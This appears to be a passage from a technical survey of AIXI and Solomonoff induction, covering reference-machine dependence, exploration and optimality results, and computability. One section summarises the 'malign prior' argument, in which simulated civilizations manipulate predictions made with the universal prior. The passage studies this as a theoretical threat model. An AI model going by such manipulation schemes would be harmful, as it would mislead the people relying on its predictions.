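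You can also leave AIXI as it is and change the intelligence measure used to score it. Let *a* be the first action AIXI takes. Suppose an environment with weight 0.99 in the measure gives reward 0 forever to any agent that starts with *a* and reward 1 forever to all others. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while a policy that starts differently scores at least 0.99. If the machine that defines the measure is dogmatic about some computable policy, that policy scores almost as high as the best possible one, even if the policy is to do nothing.

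Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This definition doesn't involve the prior's weights, so AIXI is Pareto optimal whichever machine is chosen. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal, so the property gives no reason to prefer AIXI.

To see why, suppose that a rival does better than policy π in some environment. The two must choose different actions after some shared history. Consider an environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent acts as π does and 0 forever if it doesn't. The rival does worse than π there. This environment is computable even if π is not, because a program for it needs to store only one finite history and one action. Every policy is therefore Pareto optimal, including "always press left" as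 well as AIXI.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, although they allow that it may still serve as a gold standard. Their conclusion seriously weakens the case for a single ideal agent. Defenders had argued that differences between machines shrink as evidence comes in, which is true of what each agent predicts along its own path but not of how much reward it gets.

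### Is the cautious agent making a mistake?

The dogmatic agent reasons correctly from its prior. If pulling the right arm really brought zero reward forever, we would think it wise to avoid it. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) defends this kind of restraint. As a child, one of the three wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful.

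They give a small example in which an agent with a sensible prior also stops exploring. One button always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives either 0 forever, or 0 until some unknown cycle and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of one half to the second button always giving 0 and one quarter to it giving 1 from the start. It spreads the remaining quarter over later starting times, with less for later ones. Its discount factor is 0.9.

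At the start, trying the doubtful button once is better than using only the safe one. With probability 0.25 the agent gets the highest reward forever, and otherwise it loses one cycle and returns to the safe button, for a total value of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for the safe button alone. Suppose instead that the agent tries the doubtful button in cycle 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the button will ever give a reward is now 1 in 103. Another try is worth at most (102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455, so the agent never tries again and will not find out if the button starts giving rewards in cycle 1,000.

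It is hard to call this agent irrational. It stopped looking because it expected to lose more than it would gain by looking again, which is how a sensible person treats most unlikely possibilities. The example shows that reasonable priors can also lead to lasting ignorance. But the prior still matters. This agent and the one with the two arms follow the same rule, and we approve of this one and not the other only because we find its starting beliefs more reasonable, as the relativist holds.

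### How much exploration would be enough

Someone defending a single ideal agent could ask for a standard that doesn't mention a prior. The usual candidate is asymptotic optimality, which requires that, in the long run, an agent get as much reward from its present situation onward as the best policy for the true environment would. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, distinguish two grades. An agent is strongly optimal if the gap between its value and the best possible value shrinks to zero, and weakly optimal if the average gap over its life so far shrinks to zero. A weakly optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the share of its time spent on them shrinks to zero.

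Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly optimal in all computable environments. The computer scientist Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 by proving that in some environments AIXI eventually stops exploring. He showed that the same holds for any Bayesian agent of this type.

Lattimore and Hutter then ask whether any agent can be strongly optimal, and first prove that no deterministic policy can. Suppose "up" always pays 0.5 and "down" always pays 0. With γ = 0.95, the next six cycles carry about 26% of the agent's remaining weight, so an agent that takes six downs in a row gives up about a quarter of its value. A strongly optimal agent can do this only finitely often, so after some cycle *T* it never does it again. Now consider a second world that is the same except that after *T* the sixth "down" in a row, and every further one, pays 1. The agent never takes the sixth step, so it sees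 exactly what it would see in the first world. It earns at most 0.5, while an agent that kept choosing "down" would have a value of 0.77. Both worlds are computable, and the agent can't be strongly optimal in both.

No deterministic computer program can be weakly optimal either. For any such program, there is an environment that computes the program's next action and gives a reward of 1 for any other action. Lattimore and Hutter point out that this environment must be about as complex as the agent, so it is unlikely to arise by chance in a world that isn't hostile. They add that an environment containing another learner might lead to an arms race.

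Their last negative result concerns farsighted agents. Leike defines an agent's effective horizon as the number of cycles that contain all but a small share of its remaining weight. With ordinary discounting, this number never changes. With weights of 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) for cycle *k*, it grows in proportion to the agent's age. An agent at cycle 1,000 then cares as much about everything after cycle 2,000 as about the thousand cycles before it. To rule out a reward available only after a long enough effort, this agent would repeatedly have to explore for a fixed share of its life. That much exploration prevents even weak optimality, so no policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal under this kind of discounting.

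With ordinary discounting, a weakly optimal agent does exist. Lattimore and Hutter's version picks the first environment on a list of all deterministic computable environments that fits its history, and acts as though it were true. In cycle *t* it also has a 1/*t* chance of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log *t* cycles. It would spend only around a hundred of its first million cycles exploring, but the bursts keep recurring and getting longer. Some burst will therefore eventually contain the sequence of actions needed to expose an error in its model, however long that sequence is.

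### Agents that explore to learn

Random bursts of exploration don't use what the agent already knows. Several later designs decide what to explore using a universal prior, or any other prior that gives the true environment some weight.

BayesExp, which Lattimore presented in his doctoral thesis, follows the policy with the highest expected reward until the amount it expects to learn from exploring exceeds a threshold that falls over time. It then spends a whole effective horizon on the actions it expects to change its beliefs the most. It is weakly optimal for every universal machine, provided its horizon doesn't grow too fast.

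Thompson sampling, a 1933 method for choosing between drug treatments, is simpler. In the version in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016), the agent picks one environment at random, according to its current probabilities. It follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon and then picks again. The true environment never loses all its probability, so the agent keeps picking it and following the best policy for it. If the agent picks an environment in which some policy wrongly looks better, it tries that policy and discovers the mistake. Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best possible value shrinks to zero.

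A third approach, optimism, has the agent act on the most favourable hypothesis it can't yet rule out. In *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, Sunehag and Hutter (2012) prove that this works for finite classes of environments and for larger, compact ones.

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal. Leike and colleagues describe an agent that can get a reward of 0.5 per cycle by staying where it is, or take a two-step detour that gives no reward but might one day lead to a prize. To be sure that the prize isn't there, the agent has to make the detour infinitely often. If there is no prize, the best thing to do halfway along is turn back, but the agent goes on because it has committed itself to an environment in which the prize exists. It therefore falls short of the best possible value by the same fixed amount infinitely often.

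Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, solve this with an agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. For every length of expedition, Inq considers the plan from which it expects to learn the most in that many cycles. In each cycle, the probability that it follows a given expedition is proportional to the information it expects from the whole expedition, up to a cap. Because Inq decides afresh in every cycle whether to continue, its expected reward hardly drops when it starts an expedition.

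Inq's prior contains only a finite amount of uncertainty, so Inq has only a finite amount to learn. The information it expects from each expedition therefore shrinks to zero, and so does its probability of exploring. As this happens, its predictions become accurate for the actions it doesn't take as well as for those it does. Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq's value approaches the best possible value with probability 1 in every computable environment, provided its effective horizon stays bounded.

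This doesn't contradict the earlier impossibility proof, which needs a cycle *T* after which the agent never again takes six downs in a row. For an agent that follows a fixed rule, *T* is a definite number that can go into the description of the second world. A random agent has no such number. Its probability of exploring in each cycle can shrink toward zero while it still explores infinitely often. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/*t* in cycle *t* explores about 14 times on average in its first million cycles, and 2.3 more times with each tenfold increase in the number of cycles.

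A simple dogmatic prior for the two-armed case might give 99% probability to the right arm paying zero reward forever and 1% to it paying 1. A single pull would settle which is true, and the expected information from it is about 0.056 nats. With the settings Cohen and colleagues used in their experiments, Inq would try the right arm with a probability of at least one in 18 in every cycle. It would soon discover that the dogma was false and switch to the better arm for good. Thompson sampling would act on the 1% hypothesis about once in every hundred samples, so the bad prior would wear off for both agents.

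The guarantee does not include a general estimate of how long this takes. In each cycle, Inq follows a six-step expedition with probability at most 1 in 252, and it has to make that choice six times in a row to finish. Unless its other plans recommend the same steps, the chance of finishing is at most 1 in 250 trillion. Inq is also uncomputable, like every other strongly optimal agent. Simplified versions did reasonably well in small tests. On a 10 × 10 grid with a single hidden source of reward, Inq performed about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling. On a 20 × 20 grid it again matched BayesExp and did better than Thompson sampling, which moved at random whenever it had picked an environment whose reward was too far away to plan for.

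### The price of trying everything

Inq's success with the two arms depended on the dogma being false. It pulled the right arm despite assigning a 99% probability to the pull ruining it. If the dogma had been true, the same policy would have led it to hell. Leike and Hutter make this complaint about BayesExp, which has to take exploratory actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

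This doesn't count as a failure under asymptotic optimality, which compares the agent with the best policy from its present situation onward. In hell, every policy is equally good. Cohen and colleagues point out in their 2019 paper that an agent that destroys itself in the first cycle and gets no reward from then on is asymptotically optimal.

Their 2020 paper shows that the danger is general. Suppose that an agent is strongly optimal in every computable environment and that its actual environment offers no way to keep its reward close to the maximum forever. Then any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible, meaning that from some point on, no recognisable opportunity arises in which some plan would give the event even a small fixed chance of happening.

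The proof shows that the agent must repeat every computable plan infinitely often, in every kind of situation that keeps recurring. Suppose it carries out some plan only ten times, although it keeps getting the chance. There is a computable environment that matches its whole experience but in which an eleventh attempt would unlock the highest reward forever. The agent isn't optimal there, which contradicts the assumption. If one of these plans has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is below 1 in 20,000.

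An agent with the dogmatic prior expects every untried action to lead to hell, meaning the minimum reward forever, so it never tries one. To be asymptotically optimal, an agent must take seriously every world in which an untried action leads to heaven, meaning the maximum reward forever, so it also tries the actions that lead to real traps.

The agent avoids destruction only if destruction becomes inaccessible to it, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. They compare this to a psychiatric hospital taking away a patient's pens. A real-world agent that was unable to destroy itself would also lose most of its other abilities. A slightly weaker result holds for weakly optimal agents. Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling all explore in this reckless way even if the assumption about high rewards fails.

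Exploration is much less risky if mistakes are never permanent. Leike and colleagues call an environment recoverable if an agent that has behaved as badly as possible for a long time can still switch to the best policy and lose almost nothing from then on. Thompson sampling misses some reward because it doesn't know the true environment from the start, but in recoverable environments, with suitable discounting, the average amount it misses per cycle shrinks to zero. Much of reinforcement learning theory makes a similar assumption, and Cohen and colleagues warn that algorithms designed on this assumption may fail catastrophically when it is false.

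Even without traps, an agent with a good prior can do better by not exploring. Leike and colleagues describe a slot machine with 101 arms. The first arm pays 0.99 and one of the others pays 1, but the agent doesn't know which. The agent that maximizes expected reward pulls the first arm every time, and over a hundred cycles it gets 1 unit less reward than an agent that knew the best arm. Thompson sampling tries about fifty arms before it finds the best one, and gets about 50 units less.

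Cohen and colleagues propose a more modest goal: doing at least as well as a mentor, who might be a human expert. Their agent, Mentee, never explores on its own. It hands control to the mentor when it expects to learn enough, and otherwise it maximizes expected reward. They prove that Mentee reaches this goal in the long run and that its probability of asking for help shrinks to zero. In a simple environment with a trap, it outperformed both a weak mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. Deferring to a mentor protects the agent only if the mentor avoids the traps, and it corrects the prior only where the mentor goes. If the mentor never pulls the right arm, a dogmatic Mentee may never learn what reward that arm gives.

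These agents complicate the idea of a single ideal. AIXI has the highest expected reward under its own prior, but may keep that prior's mistakes forever. Inq eventually corrects them, but judged by the same prior, it gives up reward and takes absurd risks. The two standards can nearly agree early in an agent's life. Leike and colleagues show that a Thompson sampler that gives the universal mixture itself almost all the prior weight will act like AIXI most of the time, and its Legg–Hutter score can be arbitrarily close to AIXI's. The sampler still explores forever, though, whereas AIXI may stop.

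Theorems have established that a bad prior need not wear off for AIXI as Hutter defined it. An independently justified condition on reference machines that excludes dogmatic priors would settle the wider dispute in favour of a single ideal agent. So would a standard of optimality that does not depend on a prior and rejects both the agent that never tries the right arm and the agent that must eventually try everything.

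## Can one reference machine be singled out?

The founders of the theory already doubted that a natural reference machine exists. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, recount that Andrei Kolmogorov thought in 1965 that nobody could make the choice "in a non-arbitrary way". He guessed, though, that complexities on different reasonable machines would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. The complexity of *War and Peace* would then be well defined for practical purposes, because a few hundred bits hardly matter for a text that long. They matter far more in a prior, because each bit changes the weight of a hypothesis by a factor of two.

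### What a gap in bits does to the odds

Suppose a change of machine lengthens the shortest program for one hypothesis by some number of bits, but not the one for its rival. In the button example, each green light multiplied the odds for the Right world by nine, so we can count how many green lights would cancel the change.

| Gap | Factor by which the prior odds change | Green lights needed to cancel it |
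|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 4 |
| 100 bits | about 10³⁰ | 32 |
| 10,000 bits | about 10³⁰¹⁰ | 3,155 |

An agent that can watch thousands of lights before it acts will recover from all three gaps, but one that has to act after a single light can't recover from even the smallest gap.

Bauwens and colleagues give the example of testing whether a coin is fair. Every result of 1,000 fair tosses has the same tiny probability, so probability alone doesn't explain why 1,000 tails in a row would make us suspect the coin. Complexity does, because a very short program prints that result. As a rule of thumb, a result whose shortest program is *d* bits shorter than the result is evidence against a fair coin with a p-value of 2⁻ᵈ. A result with a complexity of 980 bits on one machine would then be one-in-a-million evidence against a fair coin, but on another machine its complexity might be 1,010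 bits, which is no evidence at all. Bauwens and colleagues see no practical hope of basing a courtroom standard on any particular machine.

### Concrete machines

Leonid Levin, another founder of the field, proposed an explicit machine in 1977. He pointed out that complexity often appears in an exponent, where a gap of more than some tens of bits is intolerable. He expected his machine to differ from other natural ones by at most a few hundred bits, and one version of it by no more than several tens. Getting down to a few bits would require a very explicit idea of what "natural" means, and he thought that would be hard to achieve. As far as Bauwens and colleagues can tell, nobody has used Levin's machine since.

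The computer scientist John Tromp later designed a machine based on combinatory logic, a minimal language whose programs consist of a few basic functions applied to one another. Its universal program, which can run any other, takes only 425 bits, but the constants in theorems about the machine are large. For example, the complexity of a pair of strings is at most that of the first, plus that of the second given the shortest program for the first, plus 1,876 bits.

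The constants between ordinary programming languages are larger. An interpreter for a language such as Pascal could sometimes fit into several kilobytes on old 8-bit computers. From this rough analogy, Bauwens and colleagues estimate the constants at between 10,000 and 100,000 bits, the range Kolmogorov hoped to avoid.

### Stricter requirements

Kolmogorov required only that a machine be optimal, meaning that the complexities it assigns never exceed those of any other machine by more than a constant. Solomonoff required the machine to be universal, which is stricter because it must be able to run any other machine's programs when they are preceded by a fixed interpreter. Bauwens and colleagues prove that the stricter requirement doesn't narrow the choice, because for every optimal machine some universal machine assigns exactly the same complexities. A string that begins with a long run of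 zeros has a shorter description, so on an optimal machine it can never be the shortest program for anything. A universal machine can therefore be added behind such a run of zeros without changing any string's complexity.

Another possible requirement is that useful operations should take few bits to encode. Bauwens and colleagues show how to do this for, say, a hundred operations of one's choice. Each operation gets its own 10-bit code, and one more code passes the rest of the program to the original machine. Every complexity then rises by at most 10 bits, and applying any of the chosen operations to a string adds at most 10. This helps a mathematician who needs small constants in a particular proof. But it works equally well if one of the operations translates descriptions from green and blue into grue and bleen, so which operations get short codes depends only on the designer's choice.

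### Müller's random walk

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), the physicist Markus Müller tried to choose a reference machine based on how machines imitate one another. He reasoned that an unnatural machine should be hard to imitate. When a universal machine reads random bits, they may happen to form an interpreter for another machine, and the first machine then behaves like the second. A particular interpreter of *n* bits turns up with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Repeating this process gives a random walk from machine to machine.

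Suppose there were only two machines, with a 3-bit interpreter leading from A to B and a 5-bit interpreter leading back. The walk would leave A one time in eight and leave B one time in 32, so in the long run it would spend 80% of its time at B. These long-run shares are called the stationary distribution, and they don't depend on where the walk starts. If the walk over all universal machines had a stationary distribution, contrived machines would get little weight, and averaging over machines with these weights would give a prior without anyone having to choose it.

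Müller proved that the random process in which universal machines emulate one another has no stationary distribution. For any machine A, we can build a copy that runs A and then flips the fifth bit of the output. If we do the same for a machine B, any interpreter that makes A behave like B also makes A's copy behave like B's copy, because the flip comes after everything else. The copies are therefore connected by the same probabilities as the originals. Since every universal machine can reach every other, there can be at most one stationary distribution, and it would have to give A and its copy equal weight. The same argument applies to copies that flip the sixth bit, the seventh, or any later one, so infinitely many machines would need equal weight. Those weights cannot add up to one, as probabilities must, because their sum is either zero or infinite.

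Müller took this as a sign that every other attempt to remove the constants must also fail. Leike and Hutter, who cite his attempt, say that "no answer is in sight". A stationary distribution exists for some smaller classes of machines, but someone has to choose the class.

The same symmetry undermines the demand for short interpreters. A dogmatic prior can pass such a test in one direction with a short interpreter, but the problem is more general. Suppose we flip the fifth output bit of Python, LISP and Tromp's machine. The interpreters between the three altered machines are as short as those between the originals, so both groups satisfy a rule that requires only short interpreters within a group. Preferring the originals means naming one of them as the standard, which is the choice the rule was supposed to make unnecessary. Goodman's green and grue have the same symmetry, with the labels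 swapped from 2050 onwards instead of at the fifth bit. Something outside the theory, such as the way an agent's sensors are wired, would have to determine which labelling counts as the original.

### Doing without a privileged machine

Several papers from 2026 try to make the choice of reference machine matter less. The most direct approach averages over all universal machines. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, gives each machine a weight and updates the weights on a set of separate documents, much as a developer trains a language model. The weight gradually shifts towards machines that predict the documents well, and the usual limit on total extra loss then covers the whole set.

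Young proves that averaging over machines doesn't remove the arbitrary starting point. Each machine's prior is already an average that gives some weight to every predictor in Solomonoff's class. An average of these priors does too, so it is the prior of some single universal machine. Conversely, every Solomonoff prior, even one from a very contrived machine, equals an average over all machines for some set of weights. Young accepts that his method depends on these weights just as Solomonoff's depends on the machine.

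Another approach is to agree on a machine by convention and supply background knowledge separately. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give the reference machine a second input, which they call an oracle. It holds everything the learner already has access to, such as a snapshot of the World Wide Web. A program that needs another language can fetch an interpreter from the oracle instead of containing one. The interpreter might be 100,000 bits long, but its address in a trillion-bit oracle takes only about 40 bits, plus some overhead.

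How simple a string is then depends on what information is available. The full text of *Hamlet* is a long string, but a command to download it is much shorter, and for somebody who knows where to find the play, the title is enough. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a rival predictor can beat theirs by no more than the information about the data that its code contains and the oracle lacks, plus a constant fixed by the machine. For example, a program with next year's sports results built in would beat their predictor, but nobody can write it today.

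This goes further than Rathmanner and Hutter's proposal to measure complexity relative to existing knowledge, because it identifies exactly what a rival must have to win. Hutter once called AIXI parameterless, but here he and his co-authors give up an absolute notion of simplicity for one that depends on the observer's information. Two learners with different oracles therefore have different ideals. The arrangement of the oracle also matters, because an item that is easy to point to counts as simple. Ebtekar and colleagues note that a library of all possible books would be useless, because directions to a book would be as complex as its text, unless the librarian had made a book easy to find, for example by putting *Hamlet* on an altar. The theorem also covers only prediction, so it gives no assurance about actions that neither the agent nor its oracle has any record of.

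Müller himself now takes a third approach and counts only the claims that hold for every universal machine. In McQueen and Müller (2026), *Realism about the external world*, a realist and an idealist debate his theory that an observer's next experience is random, with probabilities from Solomonoff's formula. The theory doesn't need to single out one machine, because many statements about long sequences hold for all of them. For instance, after a long enough run of 1s, every universal machine gives a high probability to another 1. The loss bounds imply that the ratio between the probabilities any two universal machines give to the same sequence stays within a fixed limit, however long the sequence is. By contrast, a coin with a 51% chance of heads is about 10⁸⁶ times as likely as a fair coin to land heads 10,000 times in a row, and that ratio keeps growing as the run gets longer.

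Such claims provide little information about any particular moment. McQueen and Müller compare the theory to calculations in physics that hold when some quantity is small, with no exact definition of "small". That imprecision is acceptable to a theorist, but an agent in front of two buttons has to press one, and almost any choice is the best one on some reference machine.

### Would an ordinary machine be safe?

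Even if everyone agreed on an ordinary machine, its prior might still be "malign", as Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post. Solomonoff's sum counts every short program, however long it runs, and some short programs may compute whole universes with civilizations in them. Conway's Game of Life, for example, is a grid of cells that follow a few simple rules, but it can produce very rich results. Xu (2020) argues in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that some of these civilizations would want to influence the prior and could. They could simulate people who rely on it for important decisions, reproduce everything those people have seen, and then change what happens next. Anyone using the prior would have to take these altered futures seriously.

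One comment on *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* describes a hypothetical long-lived civilization that finds its physics is extremely simple in a particular model of computation, perhaps a Turing machine with 22 states. The civilization comes to believe that it exists in the imagination of someone thinking about the universal prior.

Wyeth at first rejected the argument, because a hypothesis that adds simulators to ordinary physics seemed longer than ordinary physics alone. He explains what changed his mind in Wyeth (2025), *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, which gives the name Predictoria to the universe where someone uses the prior and Adversaria to the simulators' universe. The ordinary hypothesis has to specify Predictoria's physics and starting conditions, and where in that universe the data come from. Solomonoff's prior doesn't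 assume that the predictor runs on a computer, so before any data arrive, the inside of a star or a cloud of dust is as good a candidate for the source as a robot's camera. Pointing to the camera therefore takes extra bits. The Adversaria hypothesis avoids most of them, because Adversaria's inhabitants care only about simulating decision makers. The comparison then depends on whether the physics of Adversaria takes more bits to specify than the pointer.

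Wei Dai, a commenter on Wyeth's earlier work, thinks the two hypotheses could be about equally long. If both universes have the same physics, they differ only in their starting conditions and in the final pointer. An advanced civilization might run a trillion simulations. If pointing to one of them is no harder than pointing to one planet, together they would outweigh the real Predictoria by a trillion to one, an advantage of about 40 bits of simplicity. Dai adds that Adversaria could stop each simulation after interfering and start a new one, so the simulations wouldn't lose weight as Predictoria went on seeing normal physics.

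Wyeth replies that moments simple enough to single out for interference become rarer with time. Predictoria should eventually conclude that nobody is interfering, though this could take many years. Until then the loss bounds offer little protection. If half of the prior's weight predicts interference at some crucial moment and nothing happens, the predictor loses only one bit, but the prediction may already have changed the decision.

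The plan also requires Adversaria's universe to be simple and to evolve intelligent life fairly early, because specifying a very late moment takes many bits. Its inhabitants must care about other universes, have enormous computing power and perhaps coordinate with rival simulators. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist objects that the simulators live inside computable worlds and so can't compute the prior they are supposed to manipulate. They might still approximate it, but anyone in Predictoria would have to approximate it too. Wyeth isn't sure that the argument applies to approximations. One commenter on his post noted that a limit on running time would usually exclude even our own universe as a hypothesis, because simulating it takes so much computation.

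Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks that the worry about a malign prior doesn't depend on Solomonoff's theory and that a more general argument can replace it. If so, no choice of reference machine would remove the worry. Wyeth currently thinks that the malign-prior argument has no obvious logical flaw but that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice. He also considers the argument a needlessly complicated example of how a bad prior can stop an agent from exploring.

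The search for a single reference machine would reopen if someone found a reason, independent of any prior choice of machine, to prefer one labelling of outputs to its flipped copies. Without such a reason, a machine could still be chosen by convention, and a proof of how much weight it gives to simulated civilizations would at least show whether that choice is safe.

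## Can an uncomputable agent be a limit?

Even if researchers agreed on a reference machine and proved that its prior was safe, they couldn't run the AIXI it defines, because it is uncomputable. Hutter's comparison with minimax doesn't quite fit, because a minimax program on a large enough computer would eventually halt with a perfect chess move, but no computer is large enough to run AIXI. Whether AIXI can still be the limit of real systems depends on how uncomputable it is and on how its approximations behave.

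### A pattern that each program misses

Putnam aimed his 1963 argument at Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who wanted to develop a formal logic of induction. Putnam thought an inductive method should eventually detect every computable pattern and should itself be computable, since otherwise nobody could follow it. He proved that no method can meet both conditions.

Sterkenburg gives a proof of a few lines. For any program that reads a sequence of bits and gives a probability for the next one, we can construct a sequence that it predicts badly. Each bit is the value to which the program assigns the lower probability after reading the previous bits, or 0 if the probabilities are equal. This sequence is computable, because anyone with the program can generate it. But the program never gives the correct bit a probability above one half, so its log loss is at least 1 bit per symbol, while a predictor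 with the sequence built in has zero loss.

For example, a rule that goes back to Laplace gives the next bit a probability of (number of 1s so far + 1) / (number of bits so far + 2) of being a 1. This probability starts at 1/2, so we write 0. The rule now gives another 0 a probability of 2/3, so we write 1, which returns the probability to 1/2. Continuing this way produces 010101 and so on, a pattern that is easy to spot. A better program could check for alternation, but it would fail on another sequence constructed in the same way.

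*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses the same construction to show that no program can compute Solomonoff's prior. If a program could, the prior would give the first *n* bits of its missed sequence a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. But the sequence would then be computable, so the prior would also have to give its first *n* bits at least some fixed probability, however large *n* was. If that fixed probability were 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the two bounds would contradict each other at the 1,001st bit.

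### Degrees of uncomputability

Some uncomputable quantities are further out of reach than others. Logicians sort them into levels, which they call the arithmetical hierarchy.

| Level | What a program can do | Example | Predictors and agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computable | Give the answer, to any accuracy, and stop | The millionth digit of π | Near-best play in a known computable environment |
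| Lower semicomputable | Raise its estimate towards the answer without ever passing it | The chance that a program of random bits will halt | Solomonoff's prior probability of a sequence |
| Limit computable | Revise its answer up or down and eventually settle | Whether the length of a string's shortest program is even | Solomonoff's probability for the next symbol; near-optimal AIXI |
| One level higher | Settle eventually, if it can also ask an oracle which programs halt | Whether a program will go on printing forever | Exact AIXI, at the highest |

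The prior probability of a sequence *x* is lower semicomputable because we can run all programs in parallel and add 2⁻ᴸ each time a program of *L* bits prints *x*. The total never goes down. A prediction is a ratio of two such totals, and a ratio can rise or fall. Suppose the programs found so far give a total of 3/128 to *x* followed by 1 and 1/128 to *x* followed by 0. The estimated probability of a 1 is then 3/4. If a slow 6-bit program then prints *x* followed by 0, it adds 2/128 to the second total, and the estimate drops to 1/2. Another slow program could raise it again.

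According to Sterkenburg, Putnam's argument also works at the level of limit-computable predictors, so counting them as methods doesn't avoid it. For any limit-computable predictor, the same construction, using an oracle that decides which programs halt, gives a limit-computable sequence that the predictor misses. The same happens at every higher level.

### Where AIXI falls

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI is uncomputable on every universal machine. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's actions. Another program could then run an environment that gives reward 0 for as long as the agent acts as AIXI would, and reward 1 in every cycle after its first departure. This environment has some prior weight, say one in a million. There, AIXI learns the value of its own policy, so its estimate falls towards zero and eventually below one in a million. But the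 environment has predicted every percept correctly, so its weight has not fallen, and AIXI must value a departure at one in a million or more. AIXI would therefore have to depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

Ties are a separate difficulty. If two buttons have the same value, AIXI may press either. But as a program refines its estimates of the two values, their order may keep changing forever, and no finite calculation will show that the values are equal. A program that accepts any action within ε of the best can keep its current choice until another's estimated value is clearly higher. Because the estimates converge, it switches only a finite number of times. Leike and Hutter prove that this near-optimal AIXI is limit computable on every universal machine. They also let ε shrink over time at any computable rate, so that the agent's value approaches AIXI's, and they conclude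 that little is lost by settling for near-optimality.

The result depends on how one defines value. Hutter's 2005 definition in effect counted only rewards in futures that never end. Leike and Hutter describe a choice between an action that gives a reward of 1, after which the world ends, and an action that gives a tiny reward, after which the world continues forever with no further reward. An agent that follows the 2005 definition chooses the tiny reward. Their replacement definition counts every reward the agent receives, so an agent that follows it chooses the reward of 1. It is also easier to compute.

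Their statement that exact AIXI is not limit computable needs a qualification for the same reason. The proof uses the 2005 definition and a specially built universal machine, on which even near-optimal AIXI is not limit computable. For the replacement definition, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, list exact AIXI as at most one level above limit computable. On some machine it is at least as hard as the halting problem (deciding which programs eventually stop). These bounds leave open whether exact AIXI is limit computable.

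AIXI is harder to compute than the environments it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes this as a reason to widen the class of environments so that it can include other AIXIs. Researchers have also tried to do this with devices called reflective oracles.

### What more computation achieves

Leike and Hutter hold that any ideal for a perfect agent must be limit computable, because otherwise it would be useless as a guide to practical research. A limit-computable agent has an anytime algorithm. We can stop it whenever we like and use its current answer, and if it has run for long enough, that answer will be close to the right one. Near-optimal AIXI is limit computable, so an algorithm can approach it with more computation.

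However, nobody can calculate how long the program must run. If they could, running it for that long would make the agent computable. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) proves that no general procedure can confirm that such a program has given its last answer, even if the answer changes at most once. For instance, a program can answer "no" when asked whether another program halts, then switch to "yes" if it does. A procedure that could confirm every final "no" would solve the halting problem.

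More computation can also make the current answer worse for a while, as happened when the slow 6-bit program appeared. Sterkenburg adds that anyone using a limit-computable predictor has to decide when to stop computing and act. If a program makes that decision, the predictor and the program together are computable, so there is a sequence they fail to predict. If no program could make it, nobody could have used the method in the first place.

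AIXI is a limit in one respect, since the right table of actions, if long enough, can come as close as we like to its Legg–Hutter score. But nobody can compute that table, or measure how far below AIXI a given system scores.

### Neth's dilemma

A defender of the single ideal has to answer two objections to Solomonoff's prior: it depends on the reference machine, and it is uncomputable. The usual answers are that priors built on different machines converge as data accumulate, and that computable approximations exist. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that these answers don't work together, because the approximations need not converge to one another.

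The reason is Putnam's argument that every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may give probability zero to different sequences. Neth's simplest example uses a forecaster that treats every bit as a fair coin toss. By the recipe above, the sequence it gives probability zero is an endless run of 0s. Another computable forecaster can be certain from the start that every bit will be 0. If the data are all 0s, the two disagree about the next bit forever.

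A pair of predictors closer to real approximations behaves the same way. Suppose each has room for only two hypotheses, and both give 99% to a fair coin. The first gives the remaining 1% to "all 0s" and the second gives it to "0 and 1 alternate", because different programs are short on their reference machines. After twenty 0s, the first gives another 0 a probability of 0.99995. The second ruled out its alternating hypothesis at the second bit, so it will give each bit a probability of one half forever. On alternating data, the second would learn the pattern and the first would be stuck at one half. The complete Solomonoff predictors for the same two machines would both learn either pattern.

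Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart which shows that if one prior gives some probability to an event that another rules out, the first must also give some probability that the two will polarize. When priors polarize, shared evidence drives them towards the greatest possible disagreement. In the pair above, the first forecaster becomes almost certain that every later bit will be 0, while the second gives that a probability of zero.

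Neth considers the reply that we could allow only approximations that rule out the same sequences. These would converge, but only because they share the assumption that certain computable patterns never occur, and Solomonoff's theory was supposed to require no assumption beyond computability.

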